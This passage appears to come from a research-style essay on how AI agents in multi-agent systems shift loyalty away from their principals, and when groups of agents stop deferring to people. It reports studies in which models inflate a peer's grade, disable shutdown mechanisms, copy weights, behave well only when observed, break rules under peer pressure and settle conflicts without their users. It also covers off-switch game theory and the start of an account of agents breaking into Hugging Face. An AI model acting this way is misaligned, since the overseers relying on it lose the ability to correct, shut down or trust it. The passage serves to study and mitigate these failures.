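Bringing in a different model does not reliably break a bad habit either. Cahyono took agents that had learned to accept without the log and paired them with newcomers from another model family, with the reward still in place. Within five rounds, 69 of 90 pairs had formed the habit again, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new. The newcomers always rejected at first, but they learned to stop because of the same reward.

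### Separate rewards

Rewarding reviewers separately removes one reason to protect the writer, but it would not have solved the problem in the Stanford and Georgia Tech experiment. An agent rewarded only for its own verdicts would still have earned 9 points on average by accepting and 1 by rejecting, whatever its partner did. The incentive to accept came from rewarding correct guesses, and the remedy is to score reviewers on whether they examined the evidence.

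Separate rewards also do not always make agents rivals. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game each maximised their own profit and still matched prices. But agreements between competitors can be fragile. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals in a Vending-Bench match to charge at least $2.15 per drink and then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements over the simulated year.

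A seller that breaks an agreement profits at once because customers move to the cheaper machine, but a reviewer that reports a fault benefits only if someone confirms the fault and rewards the report. The engineer could reward the reviewer for each confirmed fault, but if she checks the reports carelessly, she may teach it to invent faults, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did. Even with rewards, a reviewer might cover for another agent for some other reason, such as keeping it from being shut down.

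### Human spot checks

If the engineer rechecks 5% of the approved changes, she will find at most about 5% of the faults that the reviewers let through. Her checks are more useful for measuring how far she can trust the reviewers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share before relying on their votes.

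The sample must be large enough to catch rare faults. If 1% of approved changes contain a fault that every reviewer missed, the engineer has a 63% chance of finding at least one by inspecting 100 approvals at random, and she needs to inspect about 300 for a 95% chance. She must also inspect them properly, because glancing at three approvals and agreeing only adds another vote, probably one that the reviewers' verdict has already influenced.

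Planting faults takes less work. The engineer could insert 100 known faults into test changes and count how many get past all three reviewers. If each reviewer misses about ten and their errors are independent, probably none will get past all three. If five do, the reviewers share a blind spot, and she can check what those five have in common. The test covers only the kinds of fault she thought of planting, so she should also include faults that customers reported in past releases that all the reviewers had approved.

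## Whom agents serve when people and other agents disagree

Suppose five planted faults get past all three reviewers. The engineer now knows that her reviewers fail together, but not why. They may have overlooked the faults, or they may have noticed them and approved the release anyway, because an orchestrator's goal was to ship it or because a rejection would have got the writer switched off. Training them to find bugs would help only if they had overlooked the faults.

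### Loyalty as behaviour

Calling an agent loyal to a party means that its behaviour favours that party's interests when interests conflict, and implies nothing about feelings. Rejecting bad code doesn't show whom a reviewer serves if everybody wants good code. The law on human agents is stricter because it expects all the benefits of an agent's actions to go to the principal, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains. The paper would make an exception only for actions that break the law. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, define loyalty more narrowly, as control of information. A loyal agent in their sense doesn't reveal what an outsider could exploit or let the outsider's claims replace the evidence that its principal authorised.

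To find out whether other agents have shifted an agent's loyalty, researchers can run the same task with and without their influence:

shift = rate of acting against the principal with the influence − rate without it

For example, the reviewer might approve 4 of 100 faulty changes from a writer it has never met and 19 of 100 equally faulty changes from a writer it has worked with for months, a shift of 15 points. The 4 approvals for the unfamiliar writer are probably ordinary errors, which should be about as common whoever wrote the code. Reward hacking is harder to rule out. It should depend on the agent's score and not on who benefits, but Cahyono's agents kept approving work without the log after the rewards had ended, so a habit learned from rewards can outlast them.

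Loyalty can move away from a principal in at least five ways, and each needs its own comparison.

| | What the agent does | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| **Obedience to an orchestrator** | Follows an order that the principal has ruled out | The same order from an agent without authority |
| **Protection of peers** | Shields another agent from correction or shutdown | The same poor work when nothing will happen to the peer |
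| **Conformity** | Breaks a rule after others break it | The same task when fewer agents break the rule |
| **Commitment to a group goal** | Gives up its own task to advance the group's | The same choice when helping the group costs it points |
| **Bargains** | Drops an instruction to keep an agreement | The same situation after the principal repeats the instruction |

There is much more evidence on peers and conformity than on the other topics. The evidence for commitment to a group goal comes mainly from the Hugging Face incident, where some agents called themselves "the collective" and sacrificed themselves for it.

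### Orders from a superior

A subagent has to obey its orchestrator most of the time, or the engineer's team would get nothing done. Its loyalty has shifted from the engineer to the orchestrator only if it follows an order that it knows the engineer has ruled out. OpenAI's experience with subagent training suggests how such deference could arise, but the closest controlled evidence comes from role-play.

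In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) cast six models in unequal pairs, such as head chef and sous chef. In one test, one character made a request that a model should refuse. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of these requests from superiors and 5.2% from subordinates, while GPT-4.1 complied with 9.8% and 6.1%. Superiors also succeeded at persuasion more often than subordinates, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points.

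These differences are small, and one of the requests was for a dirty joke. A model playing a sous chef may also defer because sous chefs do, so its deference may reflect the role more than any loyalty. Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that the models simply copy the dynamics of human conversation. If so, a subagent might show the same deference in its work. The engineer could test this by having the orchestrator order the subagent to do something she has forbidden, then having an agent of the subagent's own rank send the same order.

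### Saving another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect one another without being told to. The researchers first tested seven models: three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7), Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The conference version adds Claude Opus 4.5. They call the behaviour peer-preservation. Their group's newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), stresses that the term describes only what the models did and does not imply that they are conscious or have genuine intentions.

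The tests take place in a fictional company. One model, the critic, either grades a second model or manages a server that holds the second model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the critic does its job faithfully, the company shuts the second model down. In one of the six scenarios, the critic grades the second model on a year of financial results. The accounts show steady losses, so the company's guidelines call for a C, which leads to shutdown.

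The critic also learns how well the two have worked together. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, gives the trust scores that the critic reads: 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a hostile one. The researchers looked for four kinds of behaviour:

- giving the peer a better grade than its work deserved
- disabling the shutdown mechanism
- following instructions only when people seemed to be watching
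- copying the peer's weights to another server

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all the models tested protected their peers in some way. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are the highest rates in particular scenarios, not averages. The models also protected hostile peers, but much less often.

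This gap is more informative than the high rates. The peer's work was meant to fail whatever its history, so a critic that merely graded badly or misread its instructions should have made those mistakes equally often for friends and enemies. The task also gave no points for saving the peer, so reward hacking is a poor explanation unless earlier training had rewarded kindness to collaborators.

The mere presence of a peer also made some models protect themselves more often. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. In a separate experiment with four models, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

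Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often openly refused tasks that would shut down a peer, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An engineer may find a refusal annoying, but she knows the job isn't done and can reassign it, whereas if the critic inflates the grade, she believes that the peer passed.

### Why models protect their peers

Nobody knows why the models do this. Kahn reports four possible explanations from the paper: role-play, patterns learned from training data, an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a real preference for keeping models running.

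If the last explanation meant loyalty to other AI systems, critics should protect those systems more than they protect people. The replication tested this with four models by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a bad grade. The critics protected the employee about as much as the AI peer. With 50 trials per condition, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but it doesn't support the idea that critics are more loyal to other AI systems. The result fits better with a reluctance to harm anyone, or with the human habit of softening an appraisal when a colleague's job depends on it.

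The replication covered five of the original models and found the same effect of trust in most scenarios. It tested only the kinds of behaviour for which the original effect had been statistically significant. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues then reran that model with their original setup and also got results that differed from the published ones, possibly because Google had changed the model behind its interface.

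Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain Kimi K2.5's misbehaviour. In 99% of the transcripts where it misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. Role-play could produce the same reasoning, though. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports that some critics quoted in Axios suspected the models had recognised a simulation. A model that recognises one might act out the rebellion that the story seems to invite, or behave better than it would at work. Potter and colleagues repeated the copying scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, software that companies use to run real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights frequently. Because the story was unchanged, this test doesn't rule out role-play.

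The wording of a scenario can strongly affect how models behave. In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported that models in earlier experiments had schemed to save themselves largely because their prompts stressed how important the goal was. The behaviour almost vanished without such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. However, they did include a record of friendship with a numerical score, which few workplaces keep. Testing critics that know a peer only from ordinary shared work would show how much the record affects their behaviour.

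Training changed how one small model protected its peers more than it changed how often the model did so. The replication tested OLMo-3-7B at three stages of training, and the combined rate of the four behaviours stayed between 15% and 18%. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who checked only for copying would have thought that the problem was mostly gone.

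The engineer can reduce the risk without determining the cause. She can keep her reviewers from learning what a bad verdict will do to the writer, and remove the writer's name and history from the work they see.

### Teammates who change their minds

Reviewers may side with the writer without caring about it, because they do what the other agents do or believe what the others believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (*LLMs Trust Their Own*, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. When nobody had a group label, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3% of trials. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to. In some trials they also added an ally, a peer who gave the correct answer.

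| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From the model's group** | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| **From the other group** | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

In human experiments, a single correct ally makes it much easier to resist a wrong majority, but here an outsider with the right answer made the models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. When the labels were "AI assistant" and "human participant", the models followed a wrong AI majority in 17.4% of trials and a wrong human majority in 11.8%. The models gave these answers without reasoning first. When Soffer and colleagues let them reason, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7% and most of the effects of group membership disappeared, so agents that reason before they act may show little of this behaviour.

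An agent that changes its answer after hearing from its peers may be correcting a mistake. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong and how often it corrects a wrong answer when they are right. A mitigation that only makes models less likely to change their answers raises the first rate but lowers the second.

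In a 2026 experiment described in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Viljami Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, tested whether an agent would break a rule, rather than whether it would give a wrong answer. The agent, part of a finance team, had to finish a report but was forbidden to open the folder that held a file it needed. The correct response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before every step, the agent read a shared board where ten teammates posted updates, all scripted by Check Point.

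The agent broke the rule less often when teammates argued for opening the folder. It broke it in 33% of runs with no arguments, compared with 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction was gone, 9% when they argued that breaking it was worth the cost, and 17% when one of them asked it to return a favour.

In the main experiment, the teammates argued for nothing. They first promised to obey the rule, and some later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. This series had its own baseline:

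| Teammates who reversed | Runs in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| **None** | 44% |
| **Four** | 74% |
| **Eight** | 98% |

Eight reversals produced a shift of 54 points by the formula above. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a sign of new information, whereas pressure from a teammate who pushes for a violation from the start is easy to recognise.

On this reading, the agent may have been partly reasonable. The board also carried an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. Suppose the agent gives the message a 10% chance of being true, and a teammate is twice as likely to open the folder if the message is true than if it is false. Eight independent reversals should raise that chance to about 97%. If the eight teammates are copies of one model reacting to the same message, they count as a single reversal, and the chance should rise only to 18%. The agent's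 mistake would then be to treat the copies' reversals as independent evidence. Researchers could test this reading by adding a verified notice that the rule still applies and checking whether the reversals lose their effect.

The agent never cited a teammate as its reason in more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, and in about 90% of them it gave no reason at all. Investigators of such a case would need to know which messages the agent had read, because its own explanation would not identify them.

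Laurmaa tested one model, in a scenario that Check Point had tuned so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. An agent that followed the rule more reliably might have been influenced much less. Check Point also sells software that blocks this kind of action, so it benefits if companies worry about the risk. The teammates gained nothing from the violation. The agent had two conflicting instructions from its principal, to finish the report and to stay out of the folder, and its teammates influenced which one it dropped.

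What happens to others can also affect whether an agent follows a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants subject to an environmental regulation. News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%, while news that one had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 28 percentage points.

### A contest between three agents

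Three agents cannot all obey their users if each is told to rewrite the same program in a different language. Anthropic reports that in several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents settled this conflict with a tournament to see which version performed best. The Rust agent expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and handed over the code, although their users had asked for a different language.

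This is a far better way for agents to deal with one another than what the older models did. All three agents agreed on how to end the conflict, and the test measured something that a program's users usually care about. People also accept coin tosses and competitions when they cannot all have their way.

But the agents gave up a choice that belonged to their users. The person who asked for Go might have had a team that knows no other language, and a faster program in Rust would be useless to that team. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different principals, allows three ways to settle such a conflict: the principals agree, they apply a policy agreed on beforehand, or an arbiter they have accepted decides. An agreement among the agents is not one of them. If one company owned the program, the decision belonged to whoever was in charge of it there, and the agents made it without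 asking that person.

The truce served the users, but the transfer of the code probably did not. The agents could have had the benefits of both by stopping work, running the tournament, sending the results to their users and asking them to decide. Saying who had chosen the measures would also have helped.

Whether the losing agents were disloyal is less clear. Some agents had to lose, and an agent that concludes its task has become impossible, stops and says so has done nothing wrong. The Go user could test an agent's loyalty by repeating the original instruction after the tournament. A loyal agent would reopen the question with the others or ask who has authority over the code. An agent that refused because of its agreement with the others would be putting that agreement ahead of its user.

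### Principals with opposed interests

So far the engineer has wanted her agents to be more loyal, but when two principals are on opposite sides, an agent loyal to one may be a problem for the other. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses the example of a car sale. The seller asks for $15,000 but would privately accept $12,000. If the buyer asks for the lowest price, a seller's agent trained to help whoever is talking to it may answer truthfully and cost the seller $3,000.

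Li and Shi tested 13 models on situations like this. Nine harmed their principals in fewer than 20% of cases, by revealing their secrets or refusing their reasonable requests. Three did so in more than half, almost entirely by refusing requests, such as one for a summary of the principal's own notes. The remedies Li and Shi tried reduced one kind of failure only by increasing the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone, so the company has both experience with loyal agents and a commercial interest in them.

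Developers can train for this kind of loyalty. Huang and colleagues trained small models against a simulated opponent that tried to infer private facts from the models' replies. The share of sensitive information that leaked in a single reply fell by 31 to 44 percentage points.

When an agent sells a car for someone, keeping the seller's minimum price secret costs the buyer money, but both sides expect that in a negotiation. If the seller also wants to hide failing brakes, the agent's same skill at withholding information could get the buyer killed. Huang and colleagues put legal and safety duties ahead of loyalty and assume that the principal is legitimate. A deployed agent would have to judge for itself when those duties apply, and it may hear only its principal's side.

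The purchasing assistants that Okamoto and colleagues tested often judged badly. A regulation required suppliers to hold an environmental certificate for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the wording was softer, models often stopped complying if a manager had given general permission to choose any supplier. Compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine.

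In one setting, a user's mention of a deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. These agents served the user at the expense of the public, which the regulation protects, and perhaps of the company, which would have to pay the fine. They were at least open about it, mentioning the regulation in 96% of the violations. A person who read the recommendations before the company placed the orders could have stopped most of the violations.

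Sometimes principals who disagree share one agent, as when two colleagues give the engineer's deployer contradictory instructions about tonight's release. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that without an explicit rule for such conflicts, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or most often. The engineer can prevent this by stating in advance whose decision counts and having the deployer wait until that person answers.

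A rule about whose decision counts protects only people who have a say. The drivers who overpaid at German petrol stations were not principals of any pricing agent. More loyal agents would not have helped them, because an agent perfectly loyal to its station would have had even more reason to keep prices high. The drivers needed agents that put competition law ahead of their owners' profits, or a regulator that could see the prices and act on them.

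## Why agents that each defer to people may not defer as a group

A loyal agent must still decide when to go ahead and when to ask. Suppose the engineer's deployer agent has a release ready and thinks she would want it. It can release the code at once, ask her and wait, or drop the release. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it tends to let people correct it or shut it down. One proposal for making agents corrigible is to keep them unsure of what people want. In a simple model with one agent, this uncertainty gives the agent a reason to ask. With two agents, that reason can disappear even though neither agent has changed.

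### One agent and an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put the deployer's choice into mathematical form. The agent wants whatever is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has three options:

- act: carry out the action without giving the person a chance to stop it
- wait: propose the action and let the person approve it or switch the agent off
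- switch off: do nothing, which is worth 0

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she would approve are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is still better if the range is −10 to 90, which makes the assistant 90% sure that she will like the hotel. Asking is then worth 40.5 on average, and booking at once is worth 40.

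Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better when the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

People make mistakes, however, and a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. To allow for error, the model gives the person a probability of approving an action worth *u*:

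probability of approval = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*u*/*β*))

Here *β* measures how error-prone she is. With *β* = 1, she approves an action worth 1 point 73% of the time and an action worth 3 points 95% of the time, so she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Suppose the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the agent waits when:

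|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

With *σ* = 2 and *β* = 1, the threshold is 4 / 2 = 2. A deployer that expects a release to be worth 1.8 points asks the engineer. If it expects 2.3, it releases the code without asking, and if −2.3, it drops the release without asking. At exactly 2 points, the value the deployer expects to lose through the engineer's wrong rejections equals the harm it expects her to prevent.

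Software releases usually help a little and occasionally cause a disaster, so a bell curve describes most of them poorly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Suppose a release has a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 50. If the engineer stops 90% of bad releases and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, asking the engineer prevents an average loss of 0.45 points and forgoes an average gain of about 0.05, so the deployer should ask.

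The agent may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, describes an agent that has written code to delete files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows which version the code suits. On the wrong version, old-style code does little harm, but new-style code crashes the computer. The best average result is 1 point if the agent always asks, but the average is 1.75 if it asks only about new-style code and runs old-style code at once. This is true even though the user never makes an error with the information she has. The agent could safely leave every decision to her if it could tell her everything it knew, which is difficult when the proposal is several thousand lines of code.

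### Two countries and a threatened cable network

Agrawal and colleagues ask what happens when several agents play the game at once. They call an agent individually corrigible if it likes waiting at least as much as its other options when all the other agents have switched off. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium.
2. In every equilibrium, each agent likes waiting at least as much as acting or switching off.

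They consider only pure equilibria, in which each agent makes a definite choice instead of picking at random.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI agents both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each agent can respond at once, wait for its own government's approval, or switch off. Each cell lists the first agent's payoff first.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
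|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If one agent has switched off, the other gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each agent is individually corrigible. Both waiting is an equilibrium, because each agent gets 6 and would get only 4 by switching to acting. Both acting is also an equilibrium, because each gets 3 and would get only 2 by switching to waiting, so the group fails the second condition.

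Which choice is better depends on what an agent expects of the other. Suppose it thinks the other will act with probability *p* and otherwise wait. Its average payoffs are:

- acting: 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − *p*
- waiting: 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 4*p*

Acting is better than waiting when 4 − *p* is greater than 6 − 4*p*, which is when *p* is above 2/3. At 50%, waiting scores 4 and acting scores 3.5. At 80%, acting scores 3.2 and waiting scores 2.8. A government that tells its agent to assume the worst about rivals may push the agent's estimate of *p* above 2/3.

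The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for an agent that waits while the other acts. If that payoff were 3.5, perhaps because the agent's government could answer within seconds, waiting would be better whatever the other agent did, and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

### When two actions affect each other

The two countries have different interests. The paper's theorems are more surprising because they concern two agents that serve the same person and share her payoff. The agents may disagree only about what their actions are worth.

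The value is *u*₁ if only the first agent acts, *u*₂ if only the second does, and *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) if both do. When one agent acts and the other waits, the person decides only whether the waiting agent acts. When both wait, she chooses among all four combinations, and is again more likely to choose the better ones.

Suppose the engineer has two deployers that release unrelated products, so that the combined value is simply *u*₁ + *u*₂. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if both agents are individually corrigible, then:

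- each likes waiting at least as much as its other options, whatever the other agent does
- both waiting is a Nash equilibrium
- both waiting is the only pure equilibrium if each agent strictly prefers to wait when it is alone

The result holds for any number of agents, and their beliefs don't have to follow a bell curve or agree with each other. This is because the second deployer's release adds the same amount to all three of the first deployer's options, so it cannot change which is best.

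Now suppose both deployers release parts of the same product. The first should then consider what its release adds to the second's:

*z* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) − *u*₂

Agrawal and colleagues show that when the second agent acts, the first is willing to wait if and only if *z* passes the test for a single agent. If the threshold is 2 points and each deployer expects its own release to be worth 1.8, each asks for permission when it is alone. But if customers who get both parts gain an extra 0.5, each release adds 2.3 once the other is out. That is above the threshold, so both deployers acting without permission is an equilibrium.

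Agrawal and colleagues prove that for some payoffs and beliefs, each agent is individually corrigible and yet both waiting is not the only equilibrium. They call the additive case "knife-edge" because a small departure from it can break the guarantee. But a small departure affects few agents. With a bonus of 0.5, only deployers that expect between 1.5 and 2 points change from asking to acting. They also report failures with many other ways of combining payoffs and consider failure the norm, but we can't infer from this how often real tasks have such payoffs. Some of the failures are also harmless to oversight. In one of their plots, all the agents that fail to wait switch themselves off.

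### Two advertising campaigns

In the paper's main example, a marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so the combined value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With *σ* = 1 and *β* = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent on its own would ask the manager. The table shows what each agent expects to get.

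| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. The first can gain 0.02 by launching its campaign, because the manager can then no longer run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects would lose money. Once the first has launched, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The first agent now expects to lose 0.10, but it would expect to lose 0.18 if it waited. Both launching is the only pure equilibrium, although each agent would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

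This result depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the best option open to her, waiting would be at least as good as anything else, because it leaves her the most options. She wouldn't have to be perfect for both agents to wait. With *β* = 0.4, she would approve a campaign worth 1 point 92% of the time instead of 73%, and each agent would prefer to wait even if the other had launched.

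The agents also know each other's estimates and ignore them. If they averaged the estimates, both would expect each campaign to be worth nothing and would wait. Agents that treat a colleague's disagreement as evidence are therefore less likely to end up in this position.

### Does one bad equilibrium count as failure?

The advertising agents fail by any reasonable standard, since their only pure equilibrium is the bad one. The cyber agents are harder to judge because they also have an equilibrium in which both wait, and both prefer it to the bad one.

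Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, use a stricter definition, under which a game is corrigible only if its single equilibrium is for both agents to ask. They add that if a game has several equilibria, the outcome may depend on where the agents start, whether they can learn, and how developers built them.

The cyber agents fail if the standard is a guarantee, because nothing in the game prevents them from both acting. But it would be too pessimistic to predict that they will fail. An agent with no idea what the other will do should wait, because it gives the other a 1/2 chance of acting, and acting is the better choice only if that chance is above 2/3. Two copies of one model might do even better. If each expects the other to reach the same decision, it compares 6 points for both waiting with 3 for both acting, and waits.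 Researchers would have to measure how often the agents act to find out whether the group would fail in practice.

### Taking turns

The model assumes that the agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, but in practice agents can often see what others have done. If the first cyber agent visibly commits to waiting, the second gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits too. If the first acts, the second also acts and both get 3. The first agent should therefore wait, and the two avoid the bad outcome.

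The order in which the agents commit themselves matters more for the advertising agents. If the first agent commits itself to waiting, the second also does better by waiting (0.40 against 0.39). But if the second commits itself to waiting, the first launches its campaign and the second expects only 0.03, so the second does better to launch at once and get 0.10. The manager therefore keeps control if the first agent moves first and loses it if the second does, even though the agents and their beliefs are the same.

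A promise to wait may not be enough, because an agent that waits now can still act later. Agrawal and colleagues expect communication could help agents agree to wait, but warn that agents might also use it to mislead one another.

### A firm rule to wait

Agents that always waited, whatever they expected to gain, would avoid the problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an agent five separate goals in strict order of weight: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent waits whenever it can, even if the person often errs.

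His proof concerns a single agent, but the idea also applies to the cyber crisis. If each agent placed just over 1 extra point of value on waiting, it would get more than 3 by waiting while the other acted, and both acting would no longer be an equilibrium. The bonus depends only on the agent's own choice, so the other agent cannot remove it. Binding one agent would be enough in that game, as long as the other knew about the rule, because the best reply to an agent that waits is to wait. In the advertising example, the manager would have to bind the first agent or both.

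Training may not produce the rule exactly. Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of a violation is proportional to the errors in what the agent has learned and grows with the length of the job. If the agent discounts each later step by 1%, the limit includes a factor of about 170 for a job of 100 steps and about 2.3 million for one of 1,000. The true risk may be much lower, but the proof gives little assurance about long jobs unless the errors are tiny.

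The rule must also apply to every subagent, since an orchestrator that always waits could otherwise start a subagent that doesn't. In Nayebi's design, subagents inherit the rule. He also proves that no general procedure can always determine whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever break the rule, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good understanding of an imperfect person can serve her better by sometimes departing from her instructions. A strict rule that agents must wait for approval loses that benefit. It also sends every decision to the engineer, who may start approving requests without reading them, so the design of the approval rules matters as much as the agents' willingness to follow them.

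Waiting is only one part of corrigibility as first defined. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the definition also covers not deceiving people and repairing safety measures that break. Two deployers that always wait could still mislead the engineer about what they want her to approve.

### Shared goals and rival goals

Agents that share a goal may still fail to defer. The advertising agents had a common payoff, the most cooperative setting possible, and still took the decision away from their manager. Agents that compete may also defer. Suppose two deployers each receive a score equal to the value of their own release minus the value of the other's, the releases are unrelated, and the engineer judges each one separately. The other deployer's choice then subtracts the same amount from all three of a deployer's options, so each deployer still prefers to ask.

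Dable-Heath and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. The defender has a reason to ask its human supervisor if it is unsure which response is best and believes the supervisor judges well, but not if the supervisor answers at random. Their model lets the supervisor see the attacker's move before answering and does not penalize the delay, so it leaves out the pressure that made the cyber agents act.

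They also found that when two agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, an agent sometimes became less willing to accept supervision as the human supervisor became more rational.

The main factor in both cooperative and adversarial systems is whether one agent's action changes what another gains by waiting. The engineer can reduce this effect by giving her deployers unrelated products, or by preventing either from releasing anything until she has answered both. Neither precaution depends on whether the deployers are colleagues or rivals.

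All of this assumes that agents weigh expected payoffs. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to this decision rule. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one codebase, some agents locked the others out before asking anyone, but that could have had many causes. The engineer could test her own deployers more directly by giving one of them a release that it normally asks about, telling it in some runs that the other deployer has already gone ahead, and counting how often it still asks.

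## Two large groups of agents that broke their rules in 2026

Anderson warns that a group of agents can lack safety properties that its members have, such as corrigibility, and can have dangerous abilities that no member has alone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, Google DeepMind published a study of 100 agents that it had asked to work together on mathematics. Some cheated, and others tried to stop them.

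### Impossible tasks

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task specifies a security flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the code any other way. OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

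Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and collaborate with other agents, among other things.

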